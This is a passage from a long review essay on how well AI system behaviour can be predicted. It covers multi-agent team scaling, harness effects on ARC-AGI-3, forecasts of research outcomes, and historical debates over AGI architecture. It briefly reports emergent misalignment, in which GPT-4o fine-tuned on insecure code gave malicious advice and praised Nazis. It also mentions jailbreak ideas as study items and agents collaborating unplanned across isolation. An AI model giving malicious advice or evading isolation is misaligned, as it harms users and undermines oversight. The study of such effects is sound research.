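The exact threshold is doubtful because the margin of error for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the 0.236 is exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below average to 0.7 above. The 0.236 is also uncertain, because it no longer differs clearly from zero once the calculation allows for similarity among results on the same set of tasks. After this correction, systems still succeed more often on tasks where a single agent does well, but that is hardly surprising and doesn't establish the rule.

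The rule still predicted the right direction for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set, though each result rested on only 20 tasks. It was also right about the two Gemini models in the table above, which both scored below 45% alone and did better in teams. The full formula got the direction wrong for those two models, using predicted single-agent scores instead of the measured ones the rule used.

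Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service, a setting that Kim's team hadn't tried. They registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations in which a language model played the customer. The multi-agent team consisted of an orchestrator that planned the work and talked to the customer, a database agent that looked things up and changed records, and a policy advisor that answered questions about the company's rules. In three quarters of its conversations, a single agent wrote no more than a quarter of the text that the team could write.

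These are some of the results:

| Model and type of customer service | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, telecom | 91.3% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, airline | 80.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5 nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecom | 34.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 nano, telecom | 32.7% | 19.3% |

The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations that passed basic technical checks and tied in the other, GPT-5 nano on airline service. The 45% rule was right in 10 of the 12 clear cases, but always choosing a single agent would have been right in all 12. In the only two cases where the rule clearly favored a team, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower.

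Most of the losses came from conversations in which the team used up its text budget. When Yang and Shi removed the limit, the team using Flash-Lite matched the single agent but wrote 5.5 times as much text. GPT-5 nano's team still lost by 10 points on telecom.

Yang and Shi report a serious weakness in their own experiment. The orchestrator couldn't see the definitions of the tools it was ordering the database agent to use. About 13% of its orders to change records named a tool that didn't exist, and the database agent carried out only a quarter of all such orders exactly as written. The minimum set in advance was 90%. In a quick trial where the orchestrator could see the definitions, the database agent carried out 13 of 18 orders as written, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment. The results therefore count against this team of agents as built, and a better one might do well.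 Somebody could also have predicted this failure on paper, because an agent that has never seen a list of tools will get some of their names wrong.

Yang and Shi also warn that testing such a rule by plotting a team's gain against the single agent's score can mislead. If the single agent gets lucky, its score is too high and the team's gain over it looks too small. High scores will then tend to go with small gains even if teamwork helps equally everywhere. If luck accounts for a fifth of the variation in single-agent scores, the plot will have a slope of −0.2 when the true slope is zero. To avoid this, they judged each model's ability by its scores on the other two types of customer service. They estimated a slope of −0.41, with an uncertainty range of −1.51 to +0.68, so it remains unclear whether teams help strong models less.

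They recommend using a single agent by default for this kind of design until someone shows that a team does better in the same setting with the same amount of computation.

### Does a limit on team size belong to the team or its design?

Kim and colleagues also fitted a curve to the number of turns that a team of n agents takes:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

One study predicts that ten agents would take about 157 turns, compared with the 7 that a single agent actually took. It concluded that with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four. Yet in the study's experiment with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent at around eight agents, but this doesn't show which team size is most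 successful.

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports that performance kept improving up to 128 agents. Kim's curve would give nearly 12,000 turns for a team of that size. The larger team coordinates differently, with agents publishing their findings in a shared store and reading only a little of what the others have written. The paper attributes the poor results of earlier large teams to agents having to read without limit. If that is right, Kim's curve describes only certain ways of organising a team, and a developer can't use it to rule out others.

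Some of the larger system's behaviour follows from its design. No agent has to wait for any particular other agent, and published work stays in the store when its author is absent, so a missing agent can't stop the others. In the experiments, eight agents still solved 22% of a set of mathematics problems when each was absent from four steps in five, on average. A designer could have predicted that the system would keep working, but would have needed the experiment to learn what share of the problems it would solve.

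### How teams fail

Cemri and colleagues studied the records of failed runs in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), experts first examined five systems on 150 tasks and identified 14 types of failure. The study later grew to more than 1,600 records from seven systems. The failures fall into three groups:

- The design is poor, or agents ignore the task or the roles they have been given.
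- Agents misunderstand one another or work at cross purposes.
- Nobody checks the result properly, or the team stops at the wrong time.

Cemri's team tried defining the agents' roles more clearly and organising the work better, but neither was enough to solve the problem. *The Six Sigma Agent* reports that they also concluded better models wouldn't remove all the failures, since a badly organised group of capable people can fail too.

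The list explains failures after they have happened. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects that a developer can't use it to tell from a design which of the 14 failures to expect. Kim and colleagues measured how often errors occurred in each kind of team, so a designer choosing between their four kinds can predict a little about how each is likely to fail. Agents misread messages or clashed over tasks in 12.4% of cases in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% in centralized ones. Independent teams can't fail in this way because their agents never communicate, but they overlooked information established earlier in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralized teams.

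Some failures are simple formatting errors. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a system in which a model first has to list the agents it wants to recruit in a fixed format. With a fairly small model, formatting errors that left the system without an answer made up more than half of the failures on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and 57% on a set of mathematics problems. Testing the model's mathematics wouldn't have revealed the problem, but checking whether it could produce the required list probably would have. Developers can therefore avoid some surprises by testing whether each component produces the output that the rest of the system depends on.

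That approach has limits when the causes of a failure interact, which is why *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure. If one agent gives an ambiguous instruction and another never asks for clarification, each habit may do little harm without the other, so tests of either agent alone could easily miss the failure they cause together.

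Building a team and watching it also takes more work than it might seem. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of teams that write software, reports that a success rate from ten runs has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. The study uses 1,902 runs and another 244 kept for a sealed replication. The researchers stated eight hypotheses in advance, so readers can distinguish predictions from later explanations.

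### One model, two harnesses

Even a system with only one model can change greatly. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for the same model in two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out.

The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that it can go on using earlier work. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Those two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results are:

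| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the reasoning setting could more than triple the score with the Standard harness, but it made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter, where the model did nearly perfectly at every setting. A developer who measured the value of extra reasoning in one harness and assumed it would be the same in the other would have been badly wrong. Astra also did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, so more reasoning does not always help.

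ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. It uses the Provider Adapter to test what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. Both scores measure a model together with a harness, because a model can't play the games without one.

OpenAI had met the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement at the model's low scores, which tripled when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. The importance of these features surprised OpenAI, but by September anyone who had read about it could have expected Astra to do better with them, though they would have had much less reason to expect 99.9%.

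### Unpredicted or unpredictable?

Before it released the games, ARC Prize predicted that AI systems would need more moves than people even when they won. Astra, using the Provider Adapter, needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. The forecast was wrong, but that doesn't show that nobody could have made a better one. Anyone who claims that a behaviour was unpredictable has to show that the information available beforehand was not enough to determine the outcome.

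Sometimes designers can't predict what a system will do simply because they don't know which parts can affect one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a case in which supposedly isolated agents collaborated in ways that nobody had planned.

Chance can also make an outcome hard to predict. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery and colleagues had groups of agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents each choose a name from a list and succeed if their choices match. Each agent sees a history of its earlier rounds. The group usually agrees on one name, even though nobody tells it which to use.

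Groups choosing between the names Q and M settled on M in all 40 runs, and groups choosing between Alice and Bob settled on Alice in all 40. Groups choosing between F and J settled on F in 24 of 40. Forty flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, so those groups may have had no preference.

Testing one agent can sometimes reveal what a group will do. When the list contained the whole alphabet, individual agents favoured A before they had played any rounds, and the groups also settled on A. But a preference that is hard to notice in an individual can decide the outcome for a group. In a simplified example where each agent initially chooses M 55% of the time and the group then adopts whichever name is ahead after 1,000 choices, M will win about 99.9% of the time. Telling 55% from 50% takes around 400 trials, so a developer who had tried the agent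 20 times would probably have seen nothing unusual. The group's behaviour would surprise them, but they could have predicted it by testing a single agent more times.

If chance really does decide between the names in the F and J groups, identical groups would settle on different names, and testing beforehand could not show which one a particular group would adopt. A developer could still predict that the group would agree on a name, and that each name would win about half the time over many runs.

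## How well researchers guess results before the experiment

Researchers can't run every experiment they think of, so they choose by judgement. This takes no compute, unlike the short training runs that architecture searches use as proxies. Loosemore distrusted other people's intuitions about AI designs, although Goertzel pointed out that Loosemore relied on his own. Since 2025, several teams have tested such intuitions by collecting guesses about AI experiments and comparing them with the results.

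### Picking the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave people and language models descriptions of two research ideas, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, and asked which had worked better.

The team took the ideas from conference papers and paired two ideas only if the same paper had compared them, because different papers may use different data or settings. The winner was the idea that did better on more of the paper's benchmarks, and the team dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. This left 1,585 pairs for testing and 6,000 older ones for training a model.

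Twenty-five researchers who work on language processing then judged 45 of the test pairs. Five people with a background in the topic looked at each pair, and each person spent about nine minutes on it.

| Who guessed | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, by majority vote | 22 of 45 | 48.9% |
| The best expert on each topic | 27 of 45 | 60.0% |
| GPT-4.1, after training on older pairs | 29 of 45 | 64.4% |

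The experts' vote did no better than chance. The 60% figure overstates the best experts' skill, because Wen's team picked them by their scores on these same pairs. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, but this is weak evidence of a shared intuition, since five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time.

However, the test had only 45 pairs. Chance alone could move a score by about 15 percentage points either way, so the experts may be somewhat better than random guessing, and some of the model's lead may be luck. Nine minutes is also less time than most people would spend considering a project that will take months.

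A language model might do well because it has already read the results. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues used test pairs in which at least one idea came from after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's knowledge ends. The model's search tool returned only earlier papers, and the descriptions left out the results. They also tested the model on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, and it got 63.6% right. Using unpublished projects is the best protection against leaks, but random guessing would do at least as well on these pairs about 8% of the time.

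Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% on the full test set, compared with 77% afterwards. The 52% may reflect some real knowledge, although Wen and colleagues describe models without this training as no better than random guessing. They showed each model every pair twice, in both orders, and gave credit only if it chose the better idea both times, so a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. The gain from training is still large, and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) likewise reports that small models trained on past results match or beat leading models.

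Published ideas are an unusual sample because papers seldom present a new method that lost to the old ones. A guesser could therefore do well just by picking the newer idea. Wen's team checked for this and found that the trained model was about equally accurate whether the newer idea had won or lost. But the test left out ideas that researchers tried and abandoned without publishing, which are the ones a laboratory would most like to recognise in advance.

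### Ratings before and after the work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) avoided this problem by having people carry out ideas and write up the results, whatever they were. Each of 43 researchers chose some topics and was randomly assigned an idea from one of them. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and didn't know where their idea came from.

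Expert reviewers had already rated the ideas on paper. A new group of reviewers, also unaware of the source, rated the finished projects. These are the average scores out of 10:

| | Idea on paper | Finished project |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Reviewers expected the AI's ideas to work better than the human ones, but the AI's advantage disappeared once people tried the ideas. The human ideas ended up ahead, though with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the AI ideas' larger drop.

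The average effectiveness score for human ideas hardly moved between the early and late ratings, but an average can hide large errors about individual ideas. If two ideas start with scores of 6 and 4 and finish with 4 and 6, the average stays the same even though reviewers misjudged both. Si and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the early and late ratings in most cases. The AI ideas that had excited reviewers most tended to end up slightly less exciting than the rest.

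Some of this is disagreement between reviewers, because different people gave the two sets of ratings. All the ideas also had to be feasible within three months, and 23 of the 66 people who signed up didn't finish, nearly all for personal reasons. So the experiment gives good evidence that ratings of ideas on paper are a poor guide to small language-processing projects, but less evidence about larger ones.

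### Predicting the size of an effect

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet to predict the results of 269 changes to small machine-learning programs. Language models had proposed the changes. For half of them, the models were told to suggest something that looked reasonable but would make the program worse, so the test included the sort of failure that rarely gets published.

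Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would go up or down for 82% of the changes. Kimi K3 did worst, with 69%. Predicting the size of the effect was harder. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning they shared about half their variation with the real results. Under a simple statistical model, a researcher who always ran the idea Opus 5.5 ranked highest would get about √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from the best idea. All five models underestimated large effects.

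Some mistakes were large. When asked for a harmful change to a program that identifies dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra suggested a tenfold increase in a penalty that keeps the program's weights small. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would drop by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00. Models also varied widely in how well they judged their own proposals. When trying to improve a program, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62% and Kimi K3 52%.

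Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so some of the apparent errors may be due to noise in the results. The eight tasks came from old public competitions, and the models may have read about solutions to them. No people took part, so the scores don't show whether the models predict results better than researchers do.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments after seeing earlier results from the same project. They measured each error relative to the usual change in score from one experiment to the next. Always predicting a repeat of the last score would give an average error of 0.608. After repeating 24 experiments nine times each, they estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because identical experiments give different results. The models' error is about halfway between those two figures.

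*TasteVal* also included 24 human experts, but they chose experiments rather than predicting results. Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation as the best expert on each task to reach a comparable score, though the margin of error runs from barely more efficient to more than four times as efficient. The strongest experts were more careful about chance than Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated a run. They first measured how much the results of identical runs varied, then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

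People may also be better than language models at knowing when their guesses are reliable. *SciPredict* (2026) tested predictions about experiments in the natural sciences. Experts were right about 20% of the time and language models 14% to 26%. But the experts were right 80% of the time on questions they considered predictable, and only 5% of the time on those they considered unpredictable. The models couldn't make this distinction reliably. Wen's experts gave a choice and a reason but no level of confidence, so we can't tell from that test whether AI researchers have the same ability.

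Most of the AI experiments in these tests changed a working system or compared methods for a familiar task. Someone could predict those results well and still be unable to predict how an entirely new architecture would behave, which is the kind of prediction Loosemore and his critics were arguing about.

### A result that surprised researchers

In 2025, Owain Evans and other researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for and didn't know about. The model then began to give malicious advice and praise Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Evans told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that "emergent" here does include surprise. He said his team had done "a little survey" asking people to predict the result, without revealing that the team had already found it. The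 people surveyed didn't expect it, and Evans knew of no earlier theory that had predicted it.

This informal survey covered one result, which the team already knew was strange. It is good evidence that the result was unpredicted, but it can't show how often researchers are surprised. Measuring that would require a survey that also included ordinary results.

Evans has since offered a partial explanation. The text a model learns from contains few characters who are malicious about code and kind about everything else. Generally bad characters are more common, so training may push the model towards being one of those instead. Somebody could have made this argument before the experiment. It fits the control experiments fairly well, since the misalignment mostly disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

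Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether anyone can now predict such effects before training. They wrote over 5,000 questions about whether training a particular model on particular data would make a fault, such as deception or flattery, clearly more common. Leading language models answered them poorly. Given one case where the fault increased and one where it didn't, the models gave the first a higher probability only 48% to 65% of the time (chance would be 50%).

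Chen's team did better by breaking the question into four measurements:

- how often the fault had appeared in earlier training runs
- how strongly the data encourages that particular fault
- how strongly it encourages its most prominent fault, whichever that is
- how often the model shows the fault already

A simple formula combining these ranked the two cases correctly 80% of the time, even for stronger models and new datasets. Language models supplied the judgements about the data, but the formula's weights came from the results of training 12 weaker models. Its success therefore came partly from extrapolation, and a designer with no earlier training runs couldn't repeat it. The outcomes were also measured by answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not match how a model behaves in a real conversation.

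Forecasters may need to look at fine details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to features that seem minor. For instance, the length of the answers largely explained why a few good examples at first appeared to cure it almost immediately.

### Forecasting the whole field

Experts have also made many forecasts about AI's general progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) describes a late-2025 survey that asked about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems. OpenAI had released that model on 11 December, nine days before the survey ended, so some experts may have underestimated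 a system that already existed.

The forecasting error is smaller than it looks because, according to a reader's comment under the report, this set had only 15 problems. On that count, GPT-5.2 solved five, and the median forecast was equivalent to about two. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had already solved three different ones.

Still, experts have made this kind of mistake before. The Institute found that both subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) underestimated progress on three older benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY). In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it checked 38 forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The subject experts were no more accurate overall than the superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters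 Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact by spring 2026.

These errors concern benchmark records, so they don't show that experts misjudge particular designs. A record is the best score anyone gets by any method. If 20 teams each have an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, there is an 88% chance that at least one will succeed. A researcher could be right that each team will probably fail and still be surprised when one succeeds. Someone could also forecast next year's record correctly without knowing which architecture will set it.

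## Who must prove what in disputes over architecture

Experts can't reliably tell from a description which of two AI designs will work better, so appealing to their judgement seldom settles a dispute about architecture. Instead, the parties argue about who has to supply evidence and what everyone should do in the meantime.

### Five ways to place the burden

The most common rule is that whoever makes a claim must support it. This is reasonable when other people lose little by not believing the claim yet. It helps less when one side claims that a design will reach human-level intelligence and the other claims that it never will, because both claims need support.

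People have less to prove under this rule if they claim less. One commenter on *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, an exchange about the goals of future AI systems, thought Goertzel's opponents didn't need the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. They could just point out that neither side knew anything useful about which goals are compatible with great intelligence. Anyone who thinks that intelligence leads to good goals would then have to argue for that view. But this smaller claim gives no reason to expect bad goals either.

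A second rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to depart from normal practice. Most published changes to the transformer didn't help when Narang's team retested them, so a developer whose current design works can fairly ask for evidence before adopting another. The rule is much weaker when normal practice has never achieved the goal. In 2005 no method had produced AGI, so nobody could defend an AGI design by pointing to its record.

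Claims of impossibility usually carry a heavier burden of proof than claims of possibility. A single working example shows that something is possible, but showing that it is impossible means ruling out every way of doing it. Turing did this for the halting problem, but Landgrebe and Smith have not done it for AGI. People who expect AGI still need to support their claim because they haven't built it, and an investor can reasonably ask them for evidence.

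Sometimes the burden of proof should fall on whoever can test the claim. If a company says that its model never reveals users' passwords, the company can test this in an afternoon, while critics without access to the model can't. This rule makes most sense when the company would also gain by keeping a bad result quiet. It doesn't help when nobody can run the test.

The last rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk with the larger possible loss. Trying a new attention formula in a small model might waste a few hundred dollars, but rebuilding a company's main training recipe around it might waste a year, so the rebuild calls for stronger evidence. The two sides can use this rule only if they roughly agree on the possible losses, and they often don't.

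### What Loosemore and Yudkowsky asked of each other

Yudkowsky made his first demand before Loosemore had set out his argument in full. His message, copied below Loosemore's reply, asked for one example of the theory helping somebody make better-than-random guesses about something observable. He called the subject chaos theory, which Loosemore said was a different field with no relevance to AI. Yudkowsky admitted that he might one day regret not studying complexity, but he had limited time and other people were recommending other subjects.

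This was a fair demand, because Loosemore wanted other people to change what they studied and how they worked, and one useful prediction was a small request by comparison.

Loosemore replied that the demand missed the point, because he was attacking a whole way of working. He compared himself to Copernicus, whose system needed about as many circles as Ptolemy's and at first explained no observation that Ptolemy's couldn't. Copernicus could only appeal to simplicity. Evidence against Ptolemy's system came later, in 1610, when Galileo saw Venus go through a full set of phases, like the Moon. That can't happen in Ptolemy's system, where Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun's path. Someone who attacks a whole approach may have no decisive observation at first, but they should be able to describe one that would count.

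Yudkowsky later made a similar complaint about the word "emergence", saying that people who call intelligence emergent can make no new predictions. DragonGod disagreed in *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, offering the prediction that if consciousness is emergent, no single neuron is conscious to any degree. A commenter objected, as Chalmers had, that the definition was too broad, and suggested a better way to test whether emergence is a real subject. The test was to see if researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems, keep finding unexpected uses for one another's work in different fields. That would be evidence that the subject is coherent, but no one could learn from it how to build an AI system.

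Yudkowsky also demanded examples of three subtle features of intelligence, or even one, that the Bayesian approach couldn't handle. He bet that he could describe how AIXI would handle them. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes, gives simpler ones more weight and chooses the actions with the best expected results. It would need infinite computing power to run.

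Assuming infinite computing power makes this a poor test of real designs. With enough computing power, a chess program could play perfectly by checking every possible game, but knowing that doesn't help anyone build a chess program. Loosemore correctly said that his claim was about systems people could build, and that he had never claimed an infinite computer would fail.

Researchers at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded later pointed out a failure of the kind he had asked for. AIXI treats itself as separate from the world it is learning about, so it can't properly represent the possibility that one of its actions will destroy the computer it runs on. This is a real gap in the ideal, but it has nothing to do with whether a system built from Bayesian parts will itself be Bayesian, so it wouldn't have helped Loosemore's argument.

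Loosemore's own demand was much harder to meet. Speaking through his imaginary complexity theorist, he told the Bayesians to show him a working system that formed new and increasingly abstract concepts from a realistic environment, in subjects far from its original programming. They also had to build it without any mechanism likely to make it complex.

Loosemore asked Wilson a similar question: when had he last built a complete AGI and tested its stability? Wilson replied that nobody had ever built one, so this couldn't be a standard for research, and that attempts took years or decades. The rule about who can run the test doesn't settle who must prove the claim here, because neither side could run it.

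Loosemore couldn't have passed his own test either. He wanted software that would let someone without programming skill build 100 different designs in a week, give them all the same data and compare the results. Wilson doubted that people could invent and specify designs that fast, unless the designs were very simple or nearly identical. He also disputed that the approach was new, since Douglas Lenat had tried hundreds of handmade rules of thumb and many structural changes in Eurisko, an earlier AI program that also modified itself. Loosemore could reply that Eurisko wasn't a complete AGI, though he hadn't built one either.

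A smaller test, fairer to everyone, would have been to build one Bayesian system at three sizes and measure whether it stopped working as it grew, as Loosemore had predicted. Nobody in these exchanges proposed this. Today's language models form concepts from their training text, which is part of what Loosemore asked to see. But their parts interact in the ways he associated with complexity, so they don't show that a cleanly designed Bayesian system would work.

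### Proof, intuition and guarantees

Loosemore also rejected demands for mathematical proof. When others on the list discussed proofs about an AGI's behaviour, he answered that "proofs are for mathematicians". He compared such a proof to proving that no tree could ever evolve with a red smiley face on every leaf. This is consistent with his telling the Bayesians to "prove it", because there he meant a demonstration.

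But Loosemore also made a strong negative claim. He allowed that there might be other signs of friendliness, but wrote that if working AGIs are complex, it is impossible to guarantee that one will be friendly, and people shouldn't waste time looking for absolute guarantees. That impossibility doesn't follow from complexity, because a complex system can have provable limits even if some of its behaviour can't be derived. The Game of Life, his favourite example of a complex system, has a speed limit that is easy to prove. To rule out a guarantee of friendliness, Loosemore would have had to show that friendliness can't be one of these provable limits, but he only gave reasons to expect difficulty.

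Loosemore complained, in a message that Ratcliff later quoted, that people like Goertzel said the danger wasn't significant without attacking any step of his argument, and that intuition could not in principle be a trustworthy guide to the matter. Goertzel answered that Loosemore had no proof and was relying on intuition too. He also admitted that his own case for self-tuning was only conceptual.

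Goertzel was right that he and Loosemore were in the same position, but this doesn't favour him. If neither man's intuition is worth anything, neither had a reason for his view of the danger, which Goertzel thought was small and Loosemore thought was large. Whether to go ahead then depends on what should happen when neither side can prove its case. Goertzel was developing Novamente by choice, and he and his backers would bear most of the loss if he was wrong about self-tuning, so he could reasonably carry on without convincing Loosemore. A public agency deciding whether to put its whole AI budget into Novamente would have had reason to ask for more evidence, such as a small version that kept itself stable while people made it ten and then a hundred times larger.

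Years later, Loosemore complained that an opponent had just said "No", while he had supplied arguments in published papers. Publishing an argument puts some pressure on critics to answer it, but in Walton and Macagno's terms, this shifts only the smaller burden. Loosemore still had the overall burden of showing that researchers should change their methods.

### Should researchers assume the worst?

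Loosemore's last step, that researchers should assume the worst because nobody can know the odds, was meant to make all this unnecessary.

Suppose that sticking with a method that can't work wastes 100 units of effort, and that switching to another takes 10. If the usual method fails with probability p, the expected loss from sticking with it is 100p, so switching is better when p is above 10%. Loosemore therefore only needed to show that the chance of failure was above this threshold, and he could be right to favor switching even if he was very unsure that the usual method would fail.

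This calculation assumes that the new method will work. If it fails with probability q, switching has an expected loss of 10 + 100q, so switching is better only when p is more than 10 percentage points higher than q. If the usual method has a 60% chance of failing, the new one must have less than a 50% chance. Loosemore gave many reasons to think the usual method was likely to fail, but far fewer to think the new one was likely to work.

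Researchers who know nothing about either probability can still compare the possible losses:

| Which method would work | Loss from staying | Loss from switching |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 10 |
| Only the new one | 100 | 10 |
| Only the usual one | 0 | 110 |
| Neither | 100 | 110 |

If people consider only the first two rows, the worst result is 100 for staying and 10 for switching, so assuming the worst favors switching. With all four rows, the worst result is 100 for staying and 110 for switching, so the same assumption favors staying. Loosemore's conclusion depends on leaving out the possibility that his method would fail.

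A rival who wanted to evolve intelligence in a simulated world could use the same argument against him, saying that copying human cognition might be a dead end, that nobody can know the odds, and so researchers should assume the worst and switch again. A researcher who accepted ten such arguments would put 100 units into switching and never finish a system.

If Loosemore answers that he had evidence and the rival didn't, then the odds aren't completely unknown, and he has to defend his estimate of them like anyone else.

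The argument is a better reason to support a second approach than to abandon the first. Suppose the usual method has a 60% chance of failing and the new one 80%, these chances are independent, a team for the new method costs 10, and the loss is 100 if no method works. The expected loss is 60 with the usual method alone and 90 with the new one alone. If both teams work at once, they both fail 48% of the time, so the expected loss is 10 + 48 = 58. Funding the second team is slightly better than not funding it, even though that team will probably fail. This advantage shrinks or disappears if the two methods are likely to fail for the same reasons.

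### The challenge to neural networks in 1988

Loosemore said that his opponents' designs wouldn't scale. A generation earlier, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that neural networks couldn't explain a basic feature of human thought, which they called systematicity. They argued that a person who can think one thought can also think related ones, so anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.

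The classical theory of mind, which they defended, explains this by holding that thoughts are built from symbols, roughly as sentences are built from words, and that the same symbols can fill different places. They argued that connectionist networks have no such structure, only units that excite or inhibit one another.

They placed the burden of proof on the connectionists because connectionism was the newcomer and, they thought, the classical side had essentially won the argument about thirty years earlier. They also required connectionists to show that the processes that work on thoughts follow connectionist rules. Showing that neurons form a network wasn't enough, because such a network could run a classical, symbol-handling mind, much as a computer's circuits run a program.

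*Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) explains the dilemma this created for connectionists. A network that can't explain systematicity is an inadequate theory of the mind, but one that explains it by running a classical system isn't an alternative to the classical theory. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) describes the same dilemma in order to dispute it. In 1990, Chalmers tried to avoid the dilemma by training a network to turn active sentences into passive ones. The network represented each sentence as a pattern spread over many units and transformed the whole pattern without first extracting the separate words.

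A classical architecture also allows systematic thought without guaranteeing it. A programmer can easily write a symbol system in which "John" may appear only before "loves" and "the girl" only after it. If connectionists have to show that their architecture makes systematicity inevitable, classicists should have to show the same of theirs.

Refuting one argument for the classical theory doesn't refute the theory. *Does Connectionism undermine Fodor's Language of Thought Hypothesis?* makes this distinction and examines three arguments for the hypothesis. If all three fail, the case for a classical structure is weaker than it seemed, but thought may still have one. Philosophers were still discussing the challenge in *The architecture of cognition* (2014), a book devoted to it.

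Researchers have since tested whether networks can use familiar words in new combinations. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to follow simple commands, such as "walk twice" and "run left". The training included "jump" by itself but never in a longer command. The networks got only about 1% of commands such as "jump twice" right, the sort of failure Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected.

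In 2023 the same two researchers got a very different result by changing the training. They gave a transformer a long series of small puzzles in which made-up words kept changing their meanings, so it had to learn how to combine new words. It then did about as well as people on new puzzles, although it had no built-in mechanism for handling symbols. It still failed when answers had to be longer than any in its training.

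A less encouraging result came in 2023, when Owain Evans and his colleagues asked GPT-4 to name celebrities' parents. It was right 79% of the time, but only 33% of the time when they gave it the parent and asked for the celebrity. The model could answer in both directions when the fact was in its prompt. In 2024 other researchers reduced the problem by also training models on reversed text.

To meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge in full, connectionists would need a network that reliably combines familiar ideas, an explanation of why it does so, and evidence that it isn't a classical system internally. Today's language models largely meet the first requirement. For example, they can handle both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John." The explanation and the evidence are still missing because researchers understand only part of what happens inside these models. Even a complete explanation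 of a language model wouldn't show that people think the same way, which was the original question.

Training can determine whether a network combines words well or badly, so a designer can't tell from the architecture alone which it will do. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already noted the general problem in a footnote, where they wrote that connectionist research was "almost entirely experimental" and that, despite all its mathematics, people had very little idea what the various networks were good for.

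### Is machine learning alchemy?

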